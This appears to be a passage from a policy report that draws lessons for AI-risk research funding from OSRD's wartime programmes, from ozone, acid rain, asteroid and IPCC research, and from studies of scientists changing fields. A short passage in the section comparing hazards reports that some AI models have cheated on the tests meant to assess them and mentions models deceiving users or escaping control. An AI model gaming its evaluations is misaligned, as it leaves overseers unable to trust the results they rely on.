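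The terms cost the public money. OSRD later cut the rate for universities that held many contracts and began to pay firms their actual overheads. Even so, when its accountants checked the largest contractors after the war, they found that OSRD had overpaid about half of them and underpaid a tenth. Bush's colleagues had decided that a delay would be worse than some overpayment.

Patents caused more trouble. The NDRC at first kept the power to decide who would own any invention, on the principle that the public should own what it paid for. Several companies refused to sign. A firm could lend its best engineers to improve a product it had spent years developing, then find that the government had licensed the result to competitors and denied it to the firm.

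After long negotiations, the NDRC offered a different clause that gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government a permanent free licence to use it for defence. OSRD kept the original terms for most medical research and for projects where it had supplied most of the equipment, such as the radar work at MIT. It also switched its fission contracts to those terms once a bomb looked possible. Kilgore objected that companies were getting private property from public money, but Bush accepted this in return for their cooperation.

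### Penicillin: two routes at once

OSRD achieved a lot in the penicillin programme without paying for most of the work. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernest Chain purified it a decade later, but they couldn't make enough for proper trials or find British companies that could make it in wartime. In 1941 Florey went to the United States for help.

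To produce the drug in bulk, firms could grow huge quantities of mould, or chemists could work out the structure of the molecule and make it artificially. A. N. Richards, who chaired the Committee on Medical Research, expected the artificial route to be cheaper and more practical, but nobody could be sure, so the committee backed both.

It brought in nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture to work on artificial penicillin. Several of the firms were already studying the problem, so they received token contracts with no funding. In return for a chance to patent their results, they had to send monthly reports and license their patents to the other contractors at reasonable rates.

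The committee brought together four companies, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, to produce natural penicillin with a government laboratory in Illinois that had experience growing moulds. The companies were reluctant, partly because the mould might contaminate their other products. The committee passed information between them, found them scarce equipment and helped them obtain antitrust waivers. It also took charge of the trials. Hospitals received the drug free if they sent back detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. This let doctors learn from one large body of evidence instead of many small, unconnected trials.

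Another agency, the War Production Board, organised the large penicillin factories. It approached 175 possible producers and chose about 20. In 1942 firms made around 40 million units a month, enough to treat some 40 patients at the usual dose of a million units each. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion units, enough for about 650,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

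The chemists had promised artificial penicillin within months, but they didn't succeed during the war. Backing both methods may have slowed the successful one, because companies hesitated to build factories that a cheap artificial drug could make worthless. But if Richards had backed only the method he thought more promising, the troops would have had very little penicillin. His case supports deliberately backing more than one method when a problem is urgent and experts are unsure how to solve it. It also shows that a well-organised effort with capable scientists can fail if the science is harder than they think.

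### The Manhattan Project outgrew the system

OSRD took the same approach to the bomb. In May 1942 its scientists were considering five ways to produce the uranium-235 or plutonium for a weapon, and couldn't tell which would work on a large scale. They proposed building pilot plants for all five, with the Army in charge of construction. By then they thought they were racing Germany, which later proved wrong.

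In December 1942 a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. The physics was sound, but their experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The remaining problem was mostly industrial, and OSRD wasn't equipped to solve it. On 1 May 1943 it transferred its fission contracts to the Army's Manhattan Project, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. By then it had signed over 100 fission contracts worth $19 million in total.

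The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, nearly four times OSRD's entire research spending, and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on building and running plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. Many of the scientists who designed the bomb moved to Los Alamos, a remote site in New Mexico that the Army chose for secrecy and safety. The first bomb exploded in a test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

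The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how the United States mobilised most of its scientists. They worked on dozens of problems, usually for their existing employers, and many of their projects cost much less. The Manhattan Project also built on several years of smaller contracts, which had shown which methods were worth building factories for.

### What the effort left behind

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) examines whether OSRD had lasting effects by matching the records of more than 2,200 of its contracts to US patents. The contracts led to nearly 8,000 inventions and more than 3,000 patents. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight US patents, over five times the prewar share.

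They divided American invention into clusters, each covering one type of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster, they calculated the share of its 1940s patents that came from OSRD research, then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with large and small shares. Patenting in these clusters had followed similar trends before the war, so if those with more OSRD work pulled ahead afterwards, the wartime research was a plausible cause.

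By 1970 the clusters with the most OSRD work were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than those with none. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. Related industries in the same places also gained firms and jobs. The growth doesn't seem to be explained by later federal funding or by the wartime contractors' own patents. Gross and Sampat think that skilled people and new companies attracted others, so the clusters kept growing without further help.

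However, OSRD chose places that had the best researchers, and some of those places might have done especially well from the post-war electronics boom anyway. The similar earlier trends make this less likely but don't rule it out. After the war, American patenting in OSRD's fields also rose sharply compared with foreign patenting in the same fields, which supports the view that OSRD contributed to the growth.

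The finding suggests that a few years of heavy spending could enlarge the small field of AI safety for decades. But wartime radar research also helped build a civilian electronics industry that nobody had planned. A programme that trained thousands of people to understand advanced AI could likewise strengthen the companies that build it and speed up the technology whose risks it was meant to reduce.

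Secrecy also had lasting drawbacks. Wartime officials could order inventors to keep a patent application secret, and at the peak they did so for more than half of the applications in some sensitive fields. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) summarises research by Gross which found that the orders protected sensitive technology, but also kept inventions off the market and made it harder for others to build on them. Companies that weren't government suppliers moved away from the affected subjects.

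These studies measure what followed the mobilisation better than they explain why it worked. Researchers cannot observe how the United States would have fought the war without OSRD, and much of the evidence about how the agency operated comes from the people who ran it. Gross and Sampat acknowledge both problems.

### Does AI risk meet the same conditions?

Gross and Sampat think OSRD's methods suit urgent problems in which the government is the final customer, controls how people use the results and can say clearly what technology it needs. They are more doubtful that the methods suit problems such as climate change, where solutions have to work for millions of different users.

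AI risk meets the condition of urgency only on some views. Gross and Sampat call a problem a crisis when losses can spiral unless someone contains it quickly. In 1940 newspaper readers could follow the German advance, whereas experts still disagree about how soon AI could cause severe harm. Kapoor and colleagues expect slow-moving institutions to limit the pace. In this respect AI resembles fission in 1940 more than radar, because the worst outcome is still hypothetical. The MAUD Committee could at least estimate how many kilograms of uranium a bomb would need, and other physicists could check the figure. Nobody has a comparable calculation for how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it.

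OSRD's customers were also different, because the armed forces wanted its products and could order people to use them. For example, American soldiers disliked the malaria drug atabrine because of its side effects, but General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered them to take it in 1943, and cases fell sharply the next year. A new alignment method would help only if AI developers adopted it, and they might refuse if it made their models slower or less useful. Adoption should be easier than for most climate technologies because there are few leading AI developers, but a government would probably still need to encourage it through regulation or its own buying power. Evaluations are more like OSRD's work, because officials can use the results themselves when they decide what to buy or permit.

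Some work on AI risk has a clear goal. A government could commission better defences for hospital networks, or a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and then judge whether the contractor had succeeded. Alignment is harder to specify because nobody has a reliable test for it yet. OSRD mostly applied existing science, and Conant thought that basic research should be done before a crisis. OSRD made an exception for fission, where the possible gain was enormous. A similar exception for alignment would be reasonable, but a government should expect some of the work to fail, as the wartime effort to synthesise penicillin did.

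AI risk most resembles OSRD's task in its breadth. In an article on how the wartime model applies today, Gross and Sampat note that the US government copied the Manhattan Project during the COVID-19 pandemic and got vaccines quickly, but had no comparable programme for treatments, tests or safety in schools. A government that put all its AI money into one large alignment project could leave similar gaps in network security, evaluations and the investigation of incidents. An agency like OSRD could run projects in all these areas at once and move money between them as results came in.

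A government using the contract model for AI today would have a harder time finding independent researchers. In 1940 the leading physicists were mostly at universities, and Bush's colleagues ran several of the institutions that employed them. Many leading AI researchers work for the companies whose models are causing concern. Contracts would let them stay in their jobs and keep their access to those models, but a company that tests its own model has a reason to play down bad results, whoever pays for the test. The government would need to give some contracts to outside researchers and require the companies to give them access to the models.

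## How have governments organised research on hazards that few people could see?

Since the Second World War, governments have paid for large research efforts on hazards that people could detect only with instruments or knew of only from calculations. Four of the best-documented efforts concerned the ozone layer, acid rain, asteroids and climate change. In each case, scientists identified the hazard and officials had to decide how much to spend before most voters had seen any harm. The results differed widely, and budget size explains little of the difference.

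### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn and aren't poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. By 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, annual sales of CFC-powered cans had reached 2.3 billion. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), explained what happened to the gas afterwards. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom can then take part in two reactions:

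Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃), and the second frees the chlorine atom to react again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and losing it would mean more skin cancer. But nobody had yet observed any loss. The two chemists were relying on laboratory chemistry and on measurements of CFCs in the air.

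The US government could respond quickly because it had just paid for research on another threat to the ozone layer. From 1971 to 1974 its Department of Transportation spent about $20 million and involved roughly 1,000 scientists in studying whether supersonic airliners would damage it. Many of them then studied CFCs. In 1975 Congress told NASA to study the upper atmosphere, which gave the field a permanent sponsor. CFC manufacturers also paid for university research through a joint programme they had set up in 1972.

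In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, for which manufacturers had cheap alternatives. The National Academy of Sciences' estimate of the eventual loss of ozone rose from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 2 to 4% in 1984, after chemists had measured the reactions more accurately. In 1985 countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require them to cut CFCs.

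Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey then reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay were more than a third lower than in earlier decades. Researchers there had taken the same measurement since 1957, with no particular reason to expect trouble. A NASA satellite had also recorded the losses, but its software had flagged the readings as probable errors, and NASA's researchers were still checking them when the paper appeared.

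No model had predicted such a hole, and scientists had three explanations for it. Chlorine from CFCs might be reacting on the icy clouds that form in the Antarctic winter. Winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below. Or the sun, at a peak of its activity around 1980, might have produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon, a chemist at the US atmospheric agency NOAA, led a small expedition to Antarctica that found plenty of reactive chlorine and little nitrogen dioxide. These measurements counted against the solar explanation, but they didn't directly show chlorine destroying ozone.

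About 150 scientists and support staff went to southern Chile the next year for a campaign that cost around $10 million. They had two NASA aircraft, including a converted spy plane that could fly into the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, the spy plane's instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, exactly where ozone fell.

On the same day, negotiators in Canada adopted the Montreal Protocol. So before anyone had proved what caused the hole, governments had agreed to:

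- freeze the use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s
- freeze three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers
- restrict trade in these substances with countries that stayed out
- review the science at least every four years and adjust the cuts to match.

Developing countries got ten more years to comply. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the ozone hole had played no part in the talks, because nobody could yet explain it. The formal case for the treaty rested on model forecasts of gradual ozone loss worldwide, and on American studies which found that the cuts would prevent far more harm than they cost. The hole probably did influence politicians at home.

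Proof of the cause led to much deeper cuts in CFCs. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Within days DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out and a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, so the treaty helped create the cheap substitutes that made it easy to comply with.

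The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066. The size of the hole in any one year can be misleading about this trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the largest in ten years because of unusual weather. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000. Scientists can separate the effects of the weather from those of the chemicals only because they have measured both for so long.

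The regular reviews have kept that work going. Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. A separate panel advises on technology and costs, so governments learn both what a chemical does and what could replace it. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) attributes much of the reviews' effectiveness to a well-defined mandate and consistent support from the governments that asked for them.

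### Acid rain

Acid rain research in North America began in 1963, when Gene Likens and colleagues took a routine sample of rain in a New Hampshire forest they were studying and found it far more acidic than they had expected. Power stations and other sources were releasing sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which turn into acids in the air and can fall hundreds of miles away. Only a handful of North American scientists knew of the threat in 1970, according to The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain*, but by the end of the decade most Americans had heard of it.

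President Jimmy Carter proposed a ten-year research programme on acid rain in August 1979, and Congress approved one the following June, according to the National Academies. The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) spent about $500 million in its first decade, close to what OSRD spent on all its wartime research, though a dollar was by then worth about a sixth as much. A task force of federal agencies and four national laboratories coordinated the work. Researchers surveyed lakes, measured rainfall across the country, exposed crops and young trees to acid, and listed the sources of pollution.

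Meanwhile people began to see damage they could understand. Dying red spruce trees in New England, some over 300 years old, alarmed the public in the 1980s, according to the Cary Institute, an ecological research centre. In 1988 George H. W. Bush promised to be "the environmental president". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, suggested that he let power companies trade permits to pollute, and Bush's counsel, Boyden Gray, took up the idea, according to the National Academies. Congress included permit trading in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which aimed to halve annual sulphur dioxide emissions, a cut of 10 million tons.

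NAPAP had little influence on that number. Members of Congress had been proposing cuts of about that size since the early 1980s, and the programme didn't publish the final version of its main assessment until 1991, after Bush had signed the law. Drafts were circulating by then, and according to Reason's *No Pap* (1990), they contained something to upset everyone. Industry was responsible for most of the acid in eastern lakes and streams, but only 4% of the lakes in the sample were acidic, and NAPAP found no evidence of harm to crops.

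Critics also objected that Congress needed to compare the costs and benefits of different cuts, but NAPAP gave it a huge amount of science on lakes, forests, materials and the atmosphere that few legislators could use. The 4% figure was an average, and in the Adirondack Mountains of New York about 14% of the lakes were acidic. An interim assessment in 1987 had already damaged trust, because outside scientists thought it counted lakes as acidic only if many of their fish would already have died. Some of the best-known American experts on acid rain had stayed out of the programme.

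Politics caused some of this. The Reagan administration opposed new controls and could point to the unfinished research as a reason to wait. A joint review with Canada in 1983 produced a separate summary for each country, and the two reached very different conclusions. A government that wants to delay has good reason to set up a ten-year research programme, and the programme can serve that purpose even if the research is excellent.

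In its own later account, NAPAP (2010) presents the 1990 law as the culmination of the research, monitoring and assessment of the 1980s. There is some truth in this. Legislators didn't need the final volume to learn that power stations produced most of the sulphur dioxide, or that the pollution crossed state lines. Permit trading also requires a reliable record of who emits what, and NAPAP had helped to build one. In *NAPAP*, an article on the programme's lessons, Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee called the research "unprecedented" but accepted that the effort as a whole was only partly successful.

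The law worked well. While Congress was still debating it, Kulp, who had been NAPAP's research director, expected such a cut in emissions to cost tens of billions of dollars. Emissions eventually fell by more than 70%, faster and more cheaply than planned, according to the Cary Institute. Many power companies switched to low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper to transport. Later studies found that most of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, a subject NAPAP had studied much less than lakes and forests. So Congress probably made the right decision, although it did not have the finished assessment and its reasons turned out to be incomplete.

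### Asteroids

Astronomers could estimate the probability of an asteroid disaster before anyone had experienced one. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. After an asteroid passed fairly close to Earth in 1989, Congress asked NASA to study the hazard. The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, described the annual chance of a large impact as extremely small but the consequences as catastrophic enough to justify preparing.

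About 2,000 asteroids more than a kilometre across were thought to come near Earth's orbit, and astronomers had found fewer than 10% of them. *The Spaceguard Survey* put the average time between impacts by such objects at more than 100,000 years. If impacts happen at random, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), or roughly *t*/*T* when *t* is much smaller than *T*,

where *T* is the average interval. Taking 100,000 years for *T* gives a chance of at most about 1 in 1,000 per century.

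Telescopes can show which asteroids are harmless, though they can't change an asteroid's path. Suppose astronomers find 90% of the large asteroids, calculate their orbits and learn that none will hit Earth in the next hundred years. The danger then comes only from the 10% they haven't found, and the chance of an impact falls to about 1 in 10,000. This estimate leaves out comets, and the undiscovered asteroids may differ from the rest. Even so, Congress could set a target for how many objects to find, and anyone could check progress towards it.

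NASA's advisers proposed a network of six new telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but they didn't get it. In July 1994, some twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter over a week and left dark scars visible from Earth. David Morrison, who had led the earlier study, recalled in an exchange published by SpaceRef that Congress asked for a ten-year search that same week. He added that NASA effectively rejected the recommendations made in 1995 by a committee under Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers.

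In 1998, NASA accepted a formal target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. Few people worked on the search, and NASA spent only about $4 million a year, mostly to pay small teams to use existing telescopes, including some that the US Air Force had developed for tracking satellites. According to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, astronomers reached the target at the end of 2010, about two years late. They also learned that there were only about 1,000 such asteroids, half the earlier estimate.

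In 2005 Congress gave NASA a much harder target, which was to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Even with a target this precise, Congress didn't provide the money, as *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says* points out. Astronomers had found about 40% of the objects by the deadline.

Spending rose later, partly because of another visible event. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across, which nobody had spotted in advance, exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's budget for this work went from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014 and around $150 million by the end of the decade. Much of the last increase went to the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which cost about $325 million.

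DART tested whether people could deflect an asteroid once they had found it. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid and posed no threat to Earth. Because Dimorphos passed in front of its companion at regular intervals, telescopes on the ground could time its orbit before and after the impact. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened the orbit, which had taken almost 12 hours, by about 33 minutes.

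That result applies to one asteroid of one size, and a real deflection would need years of warning. But NASA could rehearse safely on a harmless asteroid and measure the effect. The search also lets astronomers correct false alarms quickly. In February 2025 they estimated that a newly found asteroid, 2024 YR4, had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Within about a week, further observations had cut that estimate to almost zero.

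### Climate change and the IPCC

By the late 1980s scientists had measured a steady rise in carbon dioxide for thirty years and understood the basics of how it would warm the planet. They disagreed about how fast, and governments wanted advice they could trust and partly control. In 1988 two United Nations bodies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which now has 195 member states. Scientists review published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and write down what is known, how sure they are and what governments could do.

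Experts volunteer their time to work on IPCC assessments, so in practice their universities and institutes bear much of the cost. For the seventh assessment, governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people, and the IPCC (2025) chose 664 of them from 111 countries. Governments fund the IPCC itself through voluntary contributions, which help scientists from poorer countries take part.

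*Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2025) reports on interviews with 18 people who had worked on these assessments. All of them said they took part mainly for the chance to influence policy. Nearly all valued what they learned from other disciplines, and some found the work professionally rewarding, though many complained of limited recognition for it. The interviewees had held central roles, and 14 came from Europe or North America, so they may have been more enthusiastic than most participants.

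The workload of IPCC authors has become a problem. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) found that the climate literature had grown by more than 500% since the fourth assessment, far faster than the teams that had to read it. Some authors dropped out, and the others had to take over their work. The survey probably understates this, since those who left were the least likely to answer. IPCC authors quoted in Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* called the work "intense", "stressful" and "unsustainable".

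Governments first approve an outline. The authors then write and revise several drafts, with comments from outside experts and governments. Finally, delegates and authors meet to go through the summary for policymakers line by line, a process the IPCC (2024) calls "approval". The much longer chapters need only "acceptance", without discussion of each line.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when a delegate objects to a sentence in an IPCC report. The authors explain the evidence and may suggest new wording. If only a few countries remain unhappy, their delegates meet the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a separate group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If the dispute continues, it can end with a note of the disagreement or the removal of the sentence. The authors also have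 some power, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. When governments were about to delete a paragraph on climate justice from one report, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates compromised.

Approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later in treaty negotiations. One of the interviewed experts said the IPCC can "take arguments about science off the table at the climate negotiations". Approval also lets governments remove what doesn't suit them. In 2014 several rejected a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income, because it might have weakened their position in talks on what became the Paris Agreement. De Pryck also notes that approval isn't binding. The United States approved the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, then put on record that it didn't endorse all the findings.

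Disagreement can also delay the work. In December 2026 governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget but still couldn't agree on when to publish its main reports. Many developed countries and small island states wanted them by 2028, in time for a review of the Paris Agreement, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya were among those that wanted more time, saying that haste would harm the science and leave some countries out.

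The UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025) credits the IPCC's assessments with driving the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement and strongly influencing Britain's target of net zero emissions. The government was trying to recruit unpaid authors at the time, so it had a reason to praise the reports, but few people doubt that they shaped those targets. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were nevertheless more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

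Scientists who assess climate change can tell governments that they need cheap clean energy, but somebody else has to develop it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public research, subsidies in Japan and Germany that created a market, and mass production in China. If governments had paid only for assessments, they would now understand climate change well but have far fewer ways to address it. People who propose an IPCC for AI should expect it to have the same limit.

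### What the successes had in common

The ozone and asteroid programmes did most of what governments wanted from them. Acid rain policy also succeeded, although the research programme that Congress funded helped less than intended. The IPCC has succeeded at assessing climate change, but climate change has worsened.

| | Ozone | Acid rain | Asteroids | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How scientists found the hazard | Calculation in 1974; Antarctic measurements published in 1985 | Rain samples from 1963 | Evidence of past impacts; telescope surveys | Carbon dioxide records and climate models |
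| What moved governments | Forecasts of skin cancer, then the hole | Damaged lakes and dying trees; a president's promise | Comet impacts on Jupiter; Chelyabinsk | Scientists' warnings and growing public concern |
| Main instrument | NASA and industry research; a treaty with regular reviews | Ten-year federal programme (NAPAP) | Detection targets; funding for survey teams; a test mission | Unpaid assessment, approved by governments |
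| People and money | About 150 people and $10 million for the 1987 flights | About $500 million over ten years | Small teams at $4 million a year, later about $150 million | 664 authors in the current round; voluntary government funding |
| What the research changed | Deeper cuts and a full phase-out | Better records of pollution; limited effect on the size of the cut | Most large asteroids found; one successful deflection | Shared facts and targets; emissions still rose |
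| Measurable quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap substitute or remedy | Yes, within a few years | Yes, low-sulphur coal | Finding them is cheap; deflection isn't | For some uses, after decades |
| Bounded goal | End production of listed chemicals | Cut 10 million tons a year | Find 90% above a set size | Only in principle |
| Standing monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four hazards, including climate change, had a measurable quantity and a standing monitor, so those features can't be enough. They may still be necessary, since it is hard to see how governments could have tightened the Montreal Protocol without either. Climate change differs most from the others in its remedy and its goal. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and their customers hardly noticed the change to other chemicals, whereas almost everyone uses fossil fuels.

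Four cases are too few to establish what causes success, particularly when the people comparing them already know the outcomes. The ozone treaty may have worked because so few companies made CFCs, or because DuPont expected to profit from the substitutes. Some of the features were also less clear at the time. In 1987 many firms that used CFCs said that replacing them would be ruinously expensive, and power companies said much the same about cutting sulphur.

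With that caution, AI risk looks weak on most of the four. Researchers can measure how much computing power developers use to train a model and how long a task it can complete, but these are measures of capability. Nobody has a unit for how likely a model is to deceive its users or escape their control. Some models have also cheated on the tests meant to assess them, a problem chemists don't face when they measure the acidity of a lake.

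Advanced AI also has no cheap substitute. A hospital or a bank may be able to use a narrow AI system instead of a general one, but no company can yet replace its most capable model with one that does the same work and is known to be safe. Alignment research is partly an attempt to invent that substitute. The ozone case suggests that regulation could help by giving firms a reason to look for it, although DuPont's chemists already knew roughly which compounds to try.

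Some AI research has a bounded goal, such as securing hospital networks, but making advanced AI safe in general has no end point. Astronomers could measure their progress towards finding 90% of the asteroids because the asteroids stayed much the same during the search, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. The IPCC's assessment cycle of five to seven years would be far too slow to keep up with these releases.

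A standing monitor is the easiest of the four for a government to provide. The Halley Bay station recorded ozone at very little cost for almost thirty years before its data mattered. Someone would have to start keeping comparable records on AI now, repeating the same tests on each model alongside newer ones and reporting incidents consistently. But the US government gets early access to AI models only if the companies agree, whereas the British scientists needed nobody's permission to measure ozone.

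## What does it take to make researchers change what they work on?

The American scientists who moved from studying supersonic airliners to studying CFCs in the 1970s already knew most of the chemistry they needed. Few researchers are that well prepared for AI safety work, so a government that wants many more people in the field has to train beginners or persuade established researchers to pivot away from their earlier subjects. The most detailed estimates of the cost of pivoting come from medical research, and they suggest that even a small change of direction is expensive and usually doesn't last.

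### The price of a small change

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, often pays for projects that scientists propose. It also runs competitions on narrow subjects it chooses, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each competition. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work.

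He looked at some 20 million possible pairings of a scientist with a competition. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of entering any one of them. To measure how far each competition lay from a scientist's earlier work, Myers used an algorithm that compares the topics in two texts, *a* and *b*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in *a* × its weight in *b*)

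Myers compared the stated aims of each competition with the abstracts of each scientist's publications. The comparison gives a topic more weight if it comes up often in the text and less if it is common in the literature as a whole. Two abstracts that both keep mentioning dengue virus are more likely to be about similar research than two that both mention cells.

Similarity to a scientist's existing work mattered much more than money. In one version of the estimates in Myers's online appendix, a one standard deviation increase (a measure of the usual spread) in the money on offer raised the chance of entering by 2 to 4 in 10,000, while a one standard deviation increase in similarity raised it by 16 to 18 in 10,000. The effect of similarity was strongest for scientists already working on almost the same thing. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*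 (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers compared the two effects to estimate how much money would make up for a less familiar subject. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Myers put the amount at roughly $4 million for a 30% change in a scientist's work, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. The published paper's abstract says only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that a change of one standard deviation requires four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The two dollar figures agree if a 30% change is about one standard deviation and the grant lasts four years.

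"In expectation" means that scientists allow for the chance of losing. A scientist with a one in four chance of winning would need a $16 million prize to expect $4 million. A funder that made a firm offer to a particular scientist could therefore offer much less than $16 million.

A 30% change is also smaller than it sounds. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. One natural next project is a dengue vaccine in the same animals. A project about one standard deviation further away is a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019) describes this project as using a different virus but the same animal and approach.

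Winning an NIH grant changed what scientists studied. NIH panels score proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes with separate budgets, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of being funded. Myers used these differences to compare winners with similar applicants who lost. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

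The extra cost may be worthwhile. The 2018 draft found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same, but the published version says the more productive scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than make up for the extra cost. Scientists may also generally be less reluctant to change topics than these competitions suggest. NIH staff told Myers they often used the competitions to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants, and some of those gaps probably existed because scientists found the subjects unattractive.

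### What happens to the work after a pivot

Researchers have good reason to be cautious about a new subject. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied 25.8 million scientific papers and found that those furthest from an author's earlier work were the least likely to be influential. They measured each pivot by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with the journals the same author had cited in recent years:

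pivot = 1 − (*p* · *q*) / (|*p*| × |*q*|)

Here *p* lists the share of the new paper's references that go to each journal, and *q* lists the same shares for the author's earlier papers. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common.

Suppose a cryptographer's earlier papers took half their references from a cryptography journal and half from a mathematics journal. A new paper takes half from the cryptography journal and half from a machine-learning journal. With the journals in that order, *q* is (½, ½, 0) and *p* is (½, 0, ½). The products of the matching entries add up to ¼, and the product of the two vectors' lengths is ½, so the pivot is 1 − (¼ ÷ ½) = 0.5. If the new paper cited only the machine-learning journal, the pivot would be 1.

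Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The gap also appeared when they compared papers by the same person, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because weaker researchers change subject more often.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that large numbers of scientists will move far from their usual research when the need is obvious. The median pivot, a measure of how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work, was 0.82 for papers on COVID-19 and 0.60 for other papers. COVID-19 papers attracted many citations because interest in the disease was so widespread. Even so, researchers whose earlier work was further from the topic did worse than those who already worked on something related.

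Citations only partly measure what a government wants from such work. A test that stops a ministry from buying an unsafe AI system may never appear in a journal, and newcomers may get fewer citations partly because nobody in the field knows them. Citations also don't show how much a problem matters. The smallest pivots produce hits about 3.4 times as often as the largest. If only hits counted, a large pivot would still be worthwhile for society when a hit on the new problem was worth more than 3.4 times as much as one on the old. But the researcher would still have a thin publication record when applying for jobs.

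The penalty for changing fields begins early in a researcher's career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a PhD outside their earlier discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A reference from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. If the same is true of AI safety, pairing newcomers with people who already work in the field could be an inexpensive way to help them enter it.

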